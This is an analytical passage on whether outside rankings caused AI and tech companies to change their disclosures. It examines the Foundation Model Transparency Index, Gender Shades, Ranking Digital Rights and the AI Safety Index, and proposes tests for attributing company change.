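OpenAI and Anthropic each earned at most three of the 34 points for training and other inputs, but they did well on safety. They earned every point on safeguards except the one for publishing the code and prompts outsiders would need to repeat the tests, which no company earned. Both published tests of their models' risks when they released the models, and named the outside organisations they had hired to evaluate those risks. Only they and IBM published evidence of how well their safeguards work.

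Meta and DeepSeek are closer to the reverse pattern. Both release their weights, which inevitably reveals a good deal about a model's size and design. DeepSeek also disclosed how long its final training run took and what hardware it used. But DeepSeek earned only one of the five points on risks, and Meta earned none for safeguards in the model.

The two patterns partly cancel out, so the industry averages hardly differ, at 32% for risks, 31% for data acquisition and 26% for computing power. OpenAI and Anthropic, and to a lesser extent Amazon, now report on safety but disclose little about training. This is not true of most of the other companies.

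Anthropic's three points for training and other inputs all came from the questions on data acquisition. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* shows that one of them rests on a passage in the Claude 4 system card, a safety document. The passage lists public web pages up to March 2025, private data from other companies, work by paid contractors, conversations of users who had agreed to this use, and data generated by Anthropic. In Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*, Meta earns the same point for a shorter answer listing licensed data, public posts on Facebook and Instagram, and people's conversations with its chatbot. Neither answer includes quantities.

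Safety reports have not come with many other training details. OpenAI earned one of seven points on computing power for GPT-4 in both 2023 and 2024, almost certainly for naming Microsoft as its provider, and none of nine for o3 in 2025. Between 2023 and 2024, when the questions were the same, Anthropic gained four of the seven points on risks but only one on computing power. In 2025 it had no points on computing power. The numbers are small and the 2025 questions are different, but the gap between safety and training disclosure appears to have widened for these two companies.

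The questions about computing power are a useful test of the wider trend because the team changed them less than most. The average score on them rose from 17% in 2023 to 51% in 2024, then fell to 26% in 2025. AI21 Labs, for example, earned six of the seven available points in 2024 but only two of nine in 2025. IBM and Writer raised the 2025 average by getting full marks, while the other 11 companies averaged about 12%.

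Developers have disclosed little about their data throughout. Even in 2024, when almost every other area improved, their score for giving outsiders access to training data fell from 20% to 7%. Scores for disclosing the treatment of data workers rose that year from 17% to 50%, but largely because BigCode, Microsoft and Mistral stated that they had not used any outside workers, which was enough for a point. Without those three the figure was 36%, and only Stability AI both used outside workers and disclosed their pay.

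Wan and colleagues also compared the scores with estimates of computing power by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the size of AI models. Developers disclosed the least about computing power for the models thought to have used the most of it in training.

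## When outside scoring has changed technology companies

A change in a company's score doesn't show why the company changed. Outsiders have also graded technology companies on face-analysis software, privacy and safety. In the face-analysis case, researchers later checked whether the companies they had criticised improved more than those they had left alone.

Pressure here means anything outsiders do that makes it worse for a company to carry on as before or better for it to change. Attributable change is the part of a change that would not have happened without the outside work. Suppose a company gets a low score in January and publishes its model's energy use in March, but a law would have forced it to do so in September anyway. The attributable change is six months of earlier disclosure. If the company had already scheduled the publication before it saw the score, the attributable change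 is zero, although outsiders would see the same sequence of events.

Bommasani and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that it is very hard to work out why companies change their behaviour. Companies seldom explain themselves, and they usually have several reasons.

### Five channels and the traces they leave

Scores can only work through people, and different people would leave different evidence behind.

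| Channel | How it would work | Likely trace |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Embarrassment in the press | Reporters publish a ranking, and a company wants to avoid another bad one | Changes soon after the coverage, at the companies that reporters criticised and on the points they raised |
| A concrete target | Staff who are willing to improve learn exactly what would count | Changes that match the scorers' wording, even on points too dull for a newspaper |
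| An argument for sympathetic staff | Employees who already wanted a change use the score to persuade their managers | Emails, minutes and interviews, but often nothing in public |
| Customers and investors | Buyers and shareholders ask the company about its score | Purchasing questionnaires, contract terms and shareholder proposals that cite it |
| Lawmakers | Officials use the score as evidence or copy its criteria | Testimony, letters and bills that cite it, followed by changes at scored and unscored companies alike |

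Bommasani and colleagues hoped their Index would work through all five. Two of them are especially easy to miss. If a score mainly helps employees win internal arguments, outsiders will see a company change for no apparent reason. If it mainly helps lawmakers, companies that nobody scored will have to change too, so comparing scored and unscored companies will show no difference even though the score had a large effect.

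### Gender Shades and the re-test

The best-designed test of outside scoring involved software that guesses whether a face in a photograph is a man's or a woman's. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three such commercial programs, from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, which sells its software as Face++. The datasheets paper, which Gebru also co-wrote, cited this study.

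In the two existing test sets that Buolamwini and Gebru examined, about 80% and 86% of the people had lighter skin. They therefore collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, choosing countries with many women in parliament. A dermatologist made the final decision on each person's skin type. About 270 of the members were darker-skinned women.

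The programs were wrong about up to 34.7% of the darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of the lighter-skinned men. The researchers sent the companies the paper on 19 December 2017, with the company names removed. On 9 February 2018 the *New York Times* reported the results and named the companies.

In August 2018, Raji and Buolamwini ran the same photographs through the companies' then-current programs and those of two companies the first study had not covered, Amazon and Kairos (*Actionable Auditing*, 2019). The error gap in the table is the difference, in percentage points, between a program's highest and lowest error rates across groups.

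| Company | Covered in the first study | Error gap, May 2017 | Error gap, August 2018 | Overall error, August 2018 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 | 0.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 | 1.6% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 | 16.7 | 4.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5 | 6.6% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4 | 8.7% |

All three companies from the first study had narrowed their accuracy gaps, mostly by making fewer mistakes on darker-skinned women. Their error rates for this group fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points.

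If this simply reflected every face analysis company getting better data and methods that year, Amazon and Kairos should have had small gaps too. But Amazon's gap was close to the gaps IBM and Face++ had before the first study.

The main weakness is that nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they might have been improving just as fast from a worse start. This is hard to believe for Amazon. IBM improved least of the three companies, cutting its gap by 17.7 points. If Amazon had improved by the same amount, its gap in 2017 would have been about 49 points, and its program would have been wrong for about half of the darker-skinned women, roughly the same as tossing a coin. Kairos would have started with a gap of about 40 points, which is worse than any of the other three but not absurd.

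Kairos is a weak comparison in other ways. Its founder responded publicly to Gender Shades, so the company had probably felt some of the pressure. Its error rate for darker-skinned women was 22.5%, against 17.0% for IBM. With only about 270 photographs, the difference could be chance. The contrast depends mostly on how well Microsoft and Face++ did and how badly Amazon did.

The researchers also did not assign companies to the two groups at random. Buolamwini and Gebru chose their companies partly for market share. Raji and Buolamwini added Amazon after news that it was promoting face recognition to the police, and Kairos because it had joined the public discussion. Amazon had dismissed an earlier test of its software by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), so it might have responded slowly to any critic. Buolamwini co-wrote both studies, so she was partly measuring her own influence,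 although she had chosen the photographs in advance.

The timing supports the view that the research prompted the companies to act. IBM released a new version 66 days after the researchers sent the paper, Microsoft after 189 days and Face++ after 190. IBM's release came two weeks after the *New York Times* article, which is probably too soon for it to have built and tested a new version in response. The private warning and the prospect of bad publicity therefore probably influenced IBM more than the article did. Covering several competitors at once may also have helped, since none of them would want to be the last to fix the problem.

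IBM and Microsoft both referred to Gender Shades when they announced their updates, and companies rarely acknowledge outside influence more directly than that. Face++ cut its gap the most but seems to have said the least, at least in English, so a company's silence is poor evidence that outsiders had no effect.

Company statements also need checking. IBM reported an error rate of about 3.5% for darker-skinned women in its own version of the test, compared with 17.0% in the re-test. IBM had counted only the guesses its program made with more than 99% confidence.

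### What the re-test leaves open

The companies may have improved their results on the test without fixing the wider problem, so their systems could perform worse on other faces. The researchers had not shared their photographs with anyone before the re-test, but their paper contained enough detail for a company to assemble a similar set.

Progress on guessing gender also doesn't guarantee progress on other tasks. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology later tested 189 programs that check whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the program, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones. A narrow target can prompt a company to respond quickly but also encourage it to cut corners elsewhere. In trying to make its training data more varied, IBM built a collection of faces from Flickr photographs without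 the consent of the people in them.

Buolamwini (2019) also cited both studies in her testimony to the science committee of the US House of Representatives, and Kamala Harris, then a senator, referred to Gender Shades in letters to federal agencies. In June 2020 IBM left the face-recognition market and Amazon paused police use of its product for at least a year. Microsoft repeated that it would not sell face recognition to the police until Congress had passed a law regulating it.

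It is much harder to credit the researchers with these decisions than with the smaller error gaps. The announcements followed large protests for racial equality, and no comparison group can separate the effect of the protests from that of the research.

Gender Shades was also an easier case for outsiders than disclosure is. Buolamwini and Gebru could measure the fault by using the programs as ordinary customers would, and fixing it gave the companies a better product. Outsiders can't measure a secret training dataset this way, and a company doesn't improve its model by describing the data.

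### Ranking Digital Rights

Ranking Digital Rights is a closer parallel to the Index because it scores internet and telecoms companies largely on their published policies. Its *Explore the data* (2022) groups the criteria under governance, freedom of expression, and privacy. The criteria include how easily users can find the terms of service and whether a company assesses the effects of its targeted advertising on human rights.

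In 2022 Kogen published a study of the ranking's 2018 edition, which covered 26 of the world's largest companies in the sector. Kogen read the organisation's internal documents and interviewed representatives of 11 companies and 14 civil society groups. According to Bommasani and colleagues, Kogen concluded that the ranking had clearly influenced companies, and that indexes can be useful to social movements.

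The Gender Shades re-test mostly lacks this kind of evidence. Employees can say who read the ranking, who argued for a change and who resisted it, so interviews can reveal influence through staff when public records can't. Kogen's second conclusion points to a less direct route, in which campaigners use a ranking to support demands they were already making.

However, interviews are a weak way to measure the size of an effect. Even if all 11 companies were in the ranking, Kogen interviewed fewer than half of the companies ranked, and those that agreed to talk are probably the ones that take the ranking most seriously. A company's representative may also like to present a decision as a response to public concern. Without a comparison group, the interviews can't show what the companies would have done without the ranking.

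Bommasani and colleagues summarise Kogen's conclusion without listing which policies changed and which stayed the same. Influence could mean anything from rewriting a privacy policy in plainer language to no longer selling users' data. The summary is therefore better evidence that a ranking can influence companies than of how much it does.

Campaigners' use of the ranking is easier to document. They can turn each year's results into a list of demands. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Access Now & Ranking Digital Rights ask for improvements* (2022) describes how Access Now, which campaigns for digital rights, joined Ranking Digital Rights in asking 14 large platforms for improvements based on that year's scorecard.

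Investors have also used the ranking. Ranking Digital Rights says it supplied data for a range of shareholder proposals, which investors put to a company's annual meeting, and later began helping to write them. In 2022 it helped draft one that called on Meta to assess how its targeted advertising business affects human rights. Such proposals are what one would expect to see if the ranking influenced companies through their investors. But a proposal is only a request, so it shows that investors pressed a company, not that the company changed.

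The method also depends on companies being willing and able to respond. Ranking Digital Rights' *The 2022 Big Tech Scorecard* (2022) includes an essay on why Chinese companies don't talk to the organisation. The essay suggests that some may want to engage with civil society groups but that politics under Xi Jinping makes this difficult. If so, a low score puts less pressure on those companies, and a researcher who interviews only companies that respond will overestimate how well rankings work in general.

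### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies on safety. It says it influences them by "creating reputational pressure to meet higher standards". The fourth edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (preparation for extreme risks from future systems), governance, and information sharing.

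The institute's staff collect evidence on each company from public sources and a survey. Seven outside experts then give letter grades in the areas they know about, and can weigh the indicators however they like. The institute averages the experts' grades in each area and then averages the six areas, counting an A as 4 points and an F as 0. In July Anthropic came first with 2.66 points, a C+, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral got Fs.

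This approach lets the experts consider quality, which the yes-or-no questions of the Foundation Model Transparency Index mostly can't. But the institute keeps individual experts' grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether a C reflects agreement or a split between an A and an F. Some indicators also reward companies for supporting a position, such as endorsing a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe and controllable.

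The clearest response to the AI Safety Index is that some companies answer its survey. In April 2026 the institute sent all nine companies 35 questions, many about whistleblowing policies. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai replied, and the institute published their answers in full. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not reply.

In the previous edition, in December 2025, five of eight companies answered (Fortune, 2025). In *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, Cumming (2025) wrote for the institute that five companies had taken part "for the first time" and had given the public critical new information. This probably means that the number had reached five for the first time, because the 2026 report describes xAI's failure to reply as its first since the Index began. If xAI was one of the five that answered in December, at least one of July's five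 had not answered that time.

These answers are a small change that can be attributed fairly clearly to the survey. OpenAI and Meta probably wouldn't have published replies to 16 questions about how they treat whistleblowers without being asked. But answering the survey is one of the 37 indicators, so companies improve their grades a little just by taking part. A company can also describe its whistleblowing policy without changing it.

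There is much less evidence that the AI Safety Index has changed how companies behave. Of the eight companies the experts graded in both December and July, only Meta got a higher overall grade, from D to D+. OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek fell, and the other three stayed the same. The institute had added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, and one expert had joined the panel, so small changes in grade don't mean much.

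The Future of Life Institute also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger limits. The companies did this while the institute was grading them on this kind of commitment. They might have retreated further without the grades, but nobody has evidence for that.

Some companies improved their written safety frameworks before the July edition. The institute links this to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and Europe, and doesn't claim credit. It also lists progress at Meta, including a more detailed framework and rewards for people who report serious flaws, but doesn't say what prompted these changes.

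The press has noticed the grades. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) put the broken pledges in its headline. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), written for business readers, connected the grades with how well AI suppliers are governed, but warned that they don't certify how safely a particular model performs. This coverage hints that grades could influence AI companies through their customers, though a buyer who turned down a supplier because of its grade would be better evidence.

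The institute's recommendations could later provide a sharper test of its influence. For example, it wants OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to overrule the company's Safety Advisory Group. This recommendation is specific enough that, if OpenAI followed it in the next few months and staff said it had come up in the discussion, the institute could reasonably claim some of the credit. A general promise to take safety more seriously would not be evidence of the institute's influence.

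### A checklist for attribution

These cases suggest five tests for any claim that outsiders changed a company.

| Test | Question to ask | Mistake it guards against |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | What was the company doing before anyone scored it? | Crediting scorers with something the company already did |
| Comparison group | Did similar companies that nobody scored change as much? | Mistaking an industry-wide trend for an effect |
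| Timing | Did the company act after it learned of the score, and before other causes could explain the change? | Crediting scorers with existing plans |
| Testimony from inside | Do staff or internal documents connect the change with the score? | Mistaking coincidence for influence |
| Persistence | Did the change last, and did it carry over to the next product? | Counting a single gesture as a new habit |

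Comparing scored companies with similar unscored ones can become impossible when scorers cover most of a field. The AI Safety Index, for example, covers most of the leading developers, which leaves few similar companies for comparison. One solution is to compare topics instead, and check whether a company improves more on the points that scorers ask about than on similar points they leave out.

Testimony is most convincing when it is inconvenient for the person giving it. An engineer's admission that her team ignored a problem until it appeared in a newspaper is better evidence than a press release thanking researchers, which a company loses nothing by issuing.

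These cases provide the least evidence on whether changes last. Raji and Buolamwini re-tested the programs once, about eight months after the companies received the paper, and IBM later shut its product down. Changes in disclosure are harder to sustain, because a company releases a new model every few months and has to decide each time whether to publish the same facts again.

A missing baseline is the hardest gap to fill, because researchers can interview staff years later but nobody can still test the program that Amazon was selling in May 2017.

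## Did the Index cause the new disclosures?

The best evidence that the Index changed what companies publish comes from its 2024 edition, which ran from December 2023 to April 2024. Bommasani and colleagues report that companies published new information on an average of 16.6 questions during that process, which earned them an average of 14.2 points.

The Index passes the timing test easily here. If a company writes a fact on a researcher's form a few weeks after the researcher asked for it, the request is almost certainly the immediate cause. It is harder to say whether the company would have published the fact a few months later anyway, whether the ranking mattered as well as the request, and whether the disclosure lasted.

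### What companies first published in 2024

Companies usually document a model when they launch it, so new disclosures about an old model are especially good evidence that the Index had an effect. The team had already scored AI21 Labs on its Jurassic-2 model in October 2023, and the company published the model's first model card during the 2024 process. Stability AI and Aleph Alpha, a German developer, made significant changes to their existing model cards.

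Writer gave figures for training its Palmyra-X model for the first time: 8.2 × 10²³ operations, 812 megawatt-hours of electricity and 207 tonnes of carbon emissions. It also reported that 1,024 Nvidia chips had run for 74 days, for a total of 910,000 chip-hours. But running that many chips for 74 days would take about 1.8 million chip-hours, twice Writer's total. Either half the chips were idle or one of the numbers is wrong. The Index's scorers don't check such figures, so the new disclosures it prompts can be wrong.

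Six companies disclosed for the first time how much computing power they used in training. Four newly disclosed how long training took, four how much energy it used, three what hardware they used, three who owned that hardware, and two their carbon emissions. Few customers choose a chatbot based on these facts, so advertising is a poor explanation for the disclosures. Such specific disclosures are what one would expect if researchers had prompted them.

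Companies disclosed more new facts about the people who produce training data than about any other topic. Many of these were easy to disclose, such as the fact that a company had used no outside workers. Aleph Alpha was more informative, explaining that it employed all its data workers itself, in Germany and under German labour law.

Companies also published new information that received no points, on an average of about two questions each. For example, some said that data workers earned more than the local minimum wage but did not give the wage. These companies may have misjudged what the scorers wanted, but the extra answers still gave readers some information.

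### How much of the rise this explains

The average score rose by 21 points between the 2023 and 2024 editions, so the 14.2 points for new information equal about two thirds of the rise. Without them, the 14 companies would have averaged about 44.

About two more points come from the change in which companies took part. Cohere and Inflection, which declined to participate in 2024, had averaged about 28 the year before. The eight companies that returned had averaged about 39, compared with 37 for all ten. The remaining four points probably come from facts that companies published after the first edition, facts that the team missed in its own search, and differences between the returning companies and the six new ones.

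Two thirds is therefore closer to an upper limit on the Index's effect than an estimate of it. Companies would have disclosed some of the new information anyway, particularly those launching new models. Anthropic, for example, already published documentation with its major models, and it released Claude 3 in March 2024, in the middle of the process.

This problem does not affect the scores of AI21 Labs, Meta and OpenAI, because the team scored the same model from each company both times. AI21 Labs gained 50 points and OpenAI gained one, which suggests that the Index had a large effect on a small company that had disclosed little and hardly any on the maker of ChatGPT.

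Bommasani and colleagues ran the Index and also counted the new disclosures, but they published the companies' reports, so others can check the count. They claimed only that the Index "likely contributes" to the improvement, alongside other interventions.

### Being ranked and being asked

Like the Gender Shades re-test, the 2024 Index covered both companies that researchers had scored before and companies that they had not. Six of the 14 companies that Bommasani and colleagues scored in 2024 had no score from 2023. If a bad public ranking had pushed companies to disclose more, these six should have disclosed less than the other eight.

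Companies new to the Index averaged 57.5 points, less than a point behind those with earlier scores. Once the team had asked them, the newcomers disclosed about as much as companies that had spent months with a published score.

However, nobody knows what the newcomers disclosed in 2023. They may have started from a higher level, in which case the ranking helped the others catch up. The newcomers could also read the 2023 scores and criteria, so they knew what would earn a low score. Half of them had released their models' weights, compared with three of the eight returning companies, and open developers tended to score somewhat higher that year.

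The ranking may have mattered most near the bottom. Amazon, Inflection and AI21 Labs had the three lowest scores in 2023, all 25 or lower. Amazon and AI21 Labs were then among the three biggest improvers, while Inflection dropped out. This fits the suspicion that companies dislike ranking conspicuously low, although low scorers also had the most easy points left to gain.

Measuring the effect of the request itself would require a comparison with companies that did not answer it. The team could have used 01.AI, Cohere, Databricks, Inflection and xAI, which it approached in 2024 but did not score. Searching for what these five had published, as the team did for every company in 2023, would have shown whether they were becoming more open without filling in the form. The five were not a random group, so the comparison would have been imperfect but still useful.

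The request also failed on some subjects. Scores for giving outsiders access to training data fell in 2024, although the team had asked every company about it. So asking companies directly gets answers mainly where the answer is easy to give or the company is already willing to give it.

### Answers that follow the form

Wan and colleagues report that in 2025 the companies' replies to their draft scores raised the average score by nearly 10 points. The drafts must therefore have averaged about 31 out of 100, and the replies accounted for nearly a quarter of the final average.

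These points are weaker evidence than the new information from 2024. Wan and colleagues don't say how many came from facts that had never been public. Some replies only corrected the scorers' mistakes or explained an unclear answer, and a few changes came from the team applying its own criteria more consistently.

IBM's report shows more clearly how the form itself affected what a company wrote, because IBM followed the team's sample answers closely. One sample answer includes a sentence explaining that the company can't discuss what it pays certain data suppliers because its contracts forbid it. IBM used that sentence word for word, except that it replaced the invented suppliers with a real one, Webhose.

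IBM also followed the example for the languages in its training data, with a list of percentages, an "unknown" category and a note on the software that identified the languages. The figures, such as 80% English, 2.3% French and 2.1% Spanish, are IBM's own. IBM would have been unlikely to choose the same format independently, so the Index almost certainly determined how IBM presented these facts. It probably also prompted IBM to collect some of them in one place.

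IBM's score of 95 nonetheless overstates how much the company revealed. At least nine of the points came from answers that there was nothing to report. For example, IBM doesn't train its Granite models on customers' prompts, and it has no access to data on how people use the models outside the company. Such answers are easy to give, but they are useful and companies rarely volunteer them, so the Index deserves credit for getting them.

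One of IBM's points is more doubtful. The scorers credited IBM with evidence of how well its safeguards work, but IBM explains in its report that it had not measured the model's risks before adding safeguards, because the standard tests don't suit a model at that stage.

### The case of model security

Wan and colleagues credit the 2025 Index with a change in what developers disclose about protecting their models' weights from theft. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring. Companies have a reason to keep quiet about their defences, so new disclosures on this subject would be fairly impressive.

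The claim starts from a study of promises that companies made to the Biden White House. Seven companies signed the commitments in July 2023, eight more that September, and Apple in July 2024. One of the eight commitments was to protect proprietary and unreleased model weights, including from the companies' own staff.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked what the 16 signatories had published by the end of 2024 about keeping their promises. They broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no criteria, using the White House's wording. Three criteria concerned model weights: cybersecurity, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can access the weights. Eleven companies had published nothing that met any of the three.

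Wang and colleagues give the average score on weight security as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but only 17% fits their other results. An average of 22.9% would mean that the companies earned 11 of the 48 available points. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft earned two each, so Amazon and Google would have needed five between them. They could have had at most four, because no company got full marks. An average of 17% means that Amazon and Google earned one point each.

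In the 2025 Index, 8 of 13 companies described how they protect their weights, up from 5 of 16 earlier. This looks like a large improvement, and Wan and colleagues attribute it to the Index, which they say led some companies to make new disclosures.

Most of that change comes from differences in which companies were scored, because only six appear in both studies. Wan and colleagues don't name the eight companies, but readers can identify them from the scores by subject.

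| Company | Points out of three, end of 2024 (Wang and colleagues) | Credit in the 2025 Index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 2 | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2 | Yes |
| Amazon | 1 | Yes |
| Google | 1 | Yes |
| IBM | 0 | Yes |
| Meta | 0 | No |

Among these six companies, the number with some disclosure rose from four to five. IBM was the only one to go from no disclosure to some, and Meta got no credit either time.

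The other three companies with credit in 2025 were AI21 Labs, Mistral and Writer. Wang and colleagues did not score them because they had not signed the commitments, so it is unclear what they had published before. Mistral didn't write its own report in 2025, so its point presumably comes from public information the Index team found. AI21 Labs and Writer did write reports, and may well have first published their security measures in them.

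The criteria differ too. Wang and colleagues had three criteria on the subject, while the Index has one question, and a company earns the point by naming specific steps or stating that it takes none. Some companies could therefore improve from one study to the other without publishing anything new.

IBM's answer shows how little the point can mean. IBM said that anyone can download the Granite weights, which it keeps under access controls until release. The scorers summarized this as access controls before release and nothing afterwards. The answer is honest and was apparently new, but it describes the security of something IBM gives away. Meta also lets people download its models and wrote its own report, so it could have earned the point with a similar sentence, or by stating that it takes no precautions.

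Even IBM's zero for 2024 is not a completely reliable baseline. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their search was not exhaustive, and their two scorers initially agreed on only 75.6% of decisions, a lower rate than in any edition of the Index. Rishi Bommasani and Kevin Klyman, lead authors of the Index, also worked on both studies. Their involvement makes the scoring more consistent across the two, but it also means they were partly measuring their own influence.

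The Index probably led to new disclosures by IBM and perhaps by one or two other companies. The comparison of 11 silent companies out of 16 with five out of 13 is not good evidence that it did.

### Who agreed to fill in the form

The companies that wrote their own reports in 2025 scored about twice as high as the others. Because companies chose whether to take part, this doesn't mean that the Index doubles a company's disclosure by persuading it to do so.

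The six questions that anyone can check roughly indicate how much of the gap comes from that choice. They cover whether the developer has released its training code, weights, terms of use, change log and guidance on responsible use, and whether users can see the intermediate text a model produces before its answer.

On these questions, the companies that wrote reports earned 77% of the points and the others earned 58%, a difference of about 18 percentage points. Across all 100 questions, the difference is 29 points. So perhaps 60% of the advantage could reflect companies that were already more open, and the rest could come from the form.

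This estimate is very rough. Every company earned the points for terms of use and a change log, so only four questions distinguish the groups. Whether a company releases its weights also depends as much on its business model as on its attitude to disclosure. Still, the estimate suggests that a large part of the gap existed before anyone opened the form.

Anthropic's result suggests the same thing. It stopped writing its own report in 2025, yet its score fell less than those of Google, Meta, OpenAI and AI21 Labs, which kept writing theirs. But Anthropic still took part in the process, since its staff discussed the draft scores with the Index team.

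### Why companies stopped taking part

The number of companies that wrote reports fell from 14 in 2024 to 7 in 2025. If companies had come to value the Index, or to fear being left out, the number would probably have risen.

The fall by half overstates the loss of interest among companies that had taken part before. Wan and colleagues do not name Adept, Aleph Alpha or BigCode among the companies they approached in 2025, by which time they were excluding developers that were not companies or had released no foundation model that year. They may have approached one of the three, because their figures allow for one more company than they name. Of the 11 or 12 earlier participants they approached again, seven wrote a report. Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and Stability AI did not.

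The Index kept many of its earlier participants, but its growing reputation didn't attract new ones. The team approached at least eight companies that it had not contacted the year before, including Apple, Nvidia, Alibaba and DeepSeek. None wrote a report, though DeepSeek replied to its draft score.

Wan and colleagues see AI21 Labs, Writer and especially IBM as evidence that an index can shape what companies do. All three sell mainly to businesses, and in 2024 some companies told the team they were taking part because customers had asked about transparency. The three may have been receptive to the Index because they already had another reason to disclose. The Index could still have made a difference by giving companies that wanted to look trustworthy 100 specific questions to answer.

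### What companies said when they refused

Companies gave several reasons for withholding information in 2024, according to Bommasani and colleagues. These reasons help show which kinds of disclosure an outside request can change.

Some developers had the information but did not want to release it. They feared lawsuits if they described their training data, or the loss of trade secrets if they described their models. Aleph Alpha gave an unusual reason for not sharing its training data, saying German copyright law required it to delete the data after use.

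Some developers did not have the information, and producing it would have been expensive. Large companies also had trouble getting permission, since lawyers, engineers, product managers and executives might all have to approve a single answer. In a few cases, another company, such as a cloud provider, had the information.

A public score can plausibly help an employee get permission to publish a figure, because the employee can show a manager the question, the deadline and a competitor's better score. It helps much less when the company expects a lawsuit. This may be why companies disclosed far more about computing power in 2024 but gave outsiders less access to their training data.

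A score can't overcome most of the largest companies' objections to disclosure. Google told the 2025 team that it supports an industry method for counting the computing power used in training, but it won't publish the result. It argued that competitors could combine the figure with the model's size and other details to learn how Google builds its models, and that attackers could use the same information. Google also withheld its development costs, which it called highly confidential, and cited the lack of an industry standard for reporting environmental effects.

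The argument about standards is the easiest to answer, since IBM and Writer reported their energy use without a standard. The worry about competitors is more reasonable, particularly for a company with more to protect than IBM or Writer. The security argument is sometimes sound, but Google and Anthropic both earned the point for describing how they protect their weights, so they evidently consider some security details safe to publish.

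Some companies also told the team in 2024 that they shared more with their customers than they could publish. For these companies, a low score may reflect a gap in public disclosure rather than a refusal to tell anyone.

### Whether an answer is a change in practice

Stanford CRFM (2025) publishes the companies' reports on its website. A fact that appears only there is public, but it is a one-off reply to a researcher, and a customer looking through the company's own documentation won't find it.

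A company's answer to the Index would count as a change in practice if the company also put the fact in its own documents and published the equivalent for its next model without being prompted. IBM partly meets the first condition. Its report refers readers to the model cards it maintains on Hugging Face for the size of its training data, and to nine pages of a technical paper on Granite 3.0 for its list of datasets. IBM has also published the software it uses to filter the data. These materials serve the people who use IBM's models, and IBM didn't produce them merely to answer the Index.

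For other facts, IBM cites none of its own documents. It shows the calculations behind its estimates of the computation used in the final training run (5.66 × 10²³ operations) and of the languages and subjects in the data, but gives no references. The Index report may be the only place where IBM has compiled some of these figures. These answers are the most likely to have resulted from the Index, and also the easiest for IBM to drop.

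Writer disclosed its computing power for Palmyra-X in 2024 and again for Palmyra X5 in 2025. The Index asked both times, so these disclosures don't show what Writer would do if the questions stopped.

AI21 Labs is the clearest example that a developer that discloses information once may not keep disclosing it. It wrote another report in 2025 but left out the main training figures it had given a year earlier.

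Testimony from inside the companies could show whether anything changed more permanently, but little of it is public. Wan and colleagues report that companies created internal processes in 2024 to handle the Index's questions, which would be a real change in how they work. They don't say which companies did so or whether the processes continued after participation fell. The researchers name dozens of employees who dealt with them, including senior executives, but quote nobody who says the Index led to a decision to publish. By contrast, IBM and Microsoft both referred to Gender Shades when they announced their improved software.

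IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security*, a web page for potential customers, lists the company's first place in the Index among the reasons to trust its models. This doesn't show that the ranking caused IBM's disclosures, since any company would mention a good result. But advertising the ranking gives IBM a commercial reason to keep answering the researchers' questions, since it could lose its place if it answers fewer next time.

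## Law, customers, lawsuits and competition as other causes

IBM advertises its place in the Index to businesses that buy AI models, so those buyers may have influenced its disclosures as much as the researchers did. Governments, courts and competitors also give developers reasons to publish or withhold information. If one of these was the main cause, that should be evident from which companies disclosed information, on which subjects and when.

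### Business customers

The four companies in the 2025 Index that sell mainly to businesses, IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs and Amazon, averaged 68 points. The seven that sell to both businesses and consumers averaged 30, and the two consumer companies, Meta and Midjourney, averaged 22.5. The gap was widest on training data and other inputs, where the business sellers earned about five times as many points as the rest.

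All four companies that sell to businesses wrote their own reports, which explains some of their lead. But Google, Meta and OpenAI also wrote their own reports, and they averaged only 36.

Someone who uses a chatbot at home has little use for a list of data suppliers. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers care more about disclosure because they take on some of the risk of any model they build into a product. IBM's advertising appeals to this worry by pointing out that some other models were trained on pirated data.

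Amazon doesn't fit this explanation well. It counts as a business seller because Wan and colleagues sorted companies by whether they offered a consumer app, paid access for software developers, or both. Yet it scored 39, close to Google's 41. Amazon, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all belong to the Frontier Model Forum and finished in the middle of the table. Competing with the biggest developers may matter more than who the customers are, though four companies are too few to separate the two explanations.

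Customer demand fits the subjects that companies covered best in 2024. Developers earned 89% of the available points for documentation aimed at businesses building on their models, but 15% for information about a model's effects on society. Bommasani and colleagues note that good documentation makes a model easier to sell. But few customers are likely to have asked IBM and Writer how much water they used in training. Customers probably gave these companies a reason to take part, and the Index's questions then determined much of what they wrote.

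Customers can also reduce public disclosure. Some companies told the Index team that they share more with clients than they publish, and a client who gets an answer privately has less reason to press for a public one. Bommasani and colleagues want governments to use their buying power to get companies to publish more. In the United States, a law that forces companies to publish information can conflict with the constitutional protection of free speech, but a government can decline to buy from a company that refuses.

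### Promises to governments and state laws

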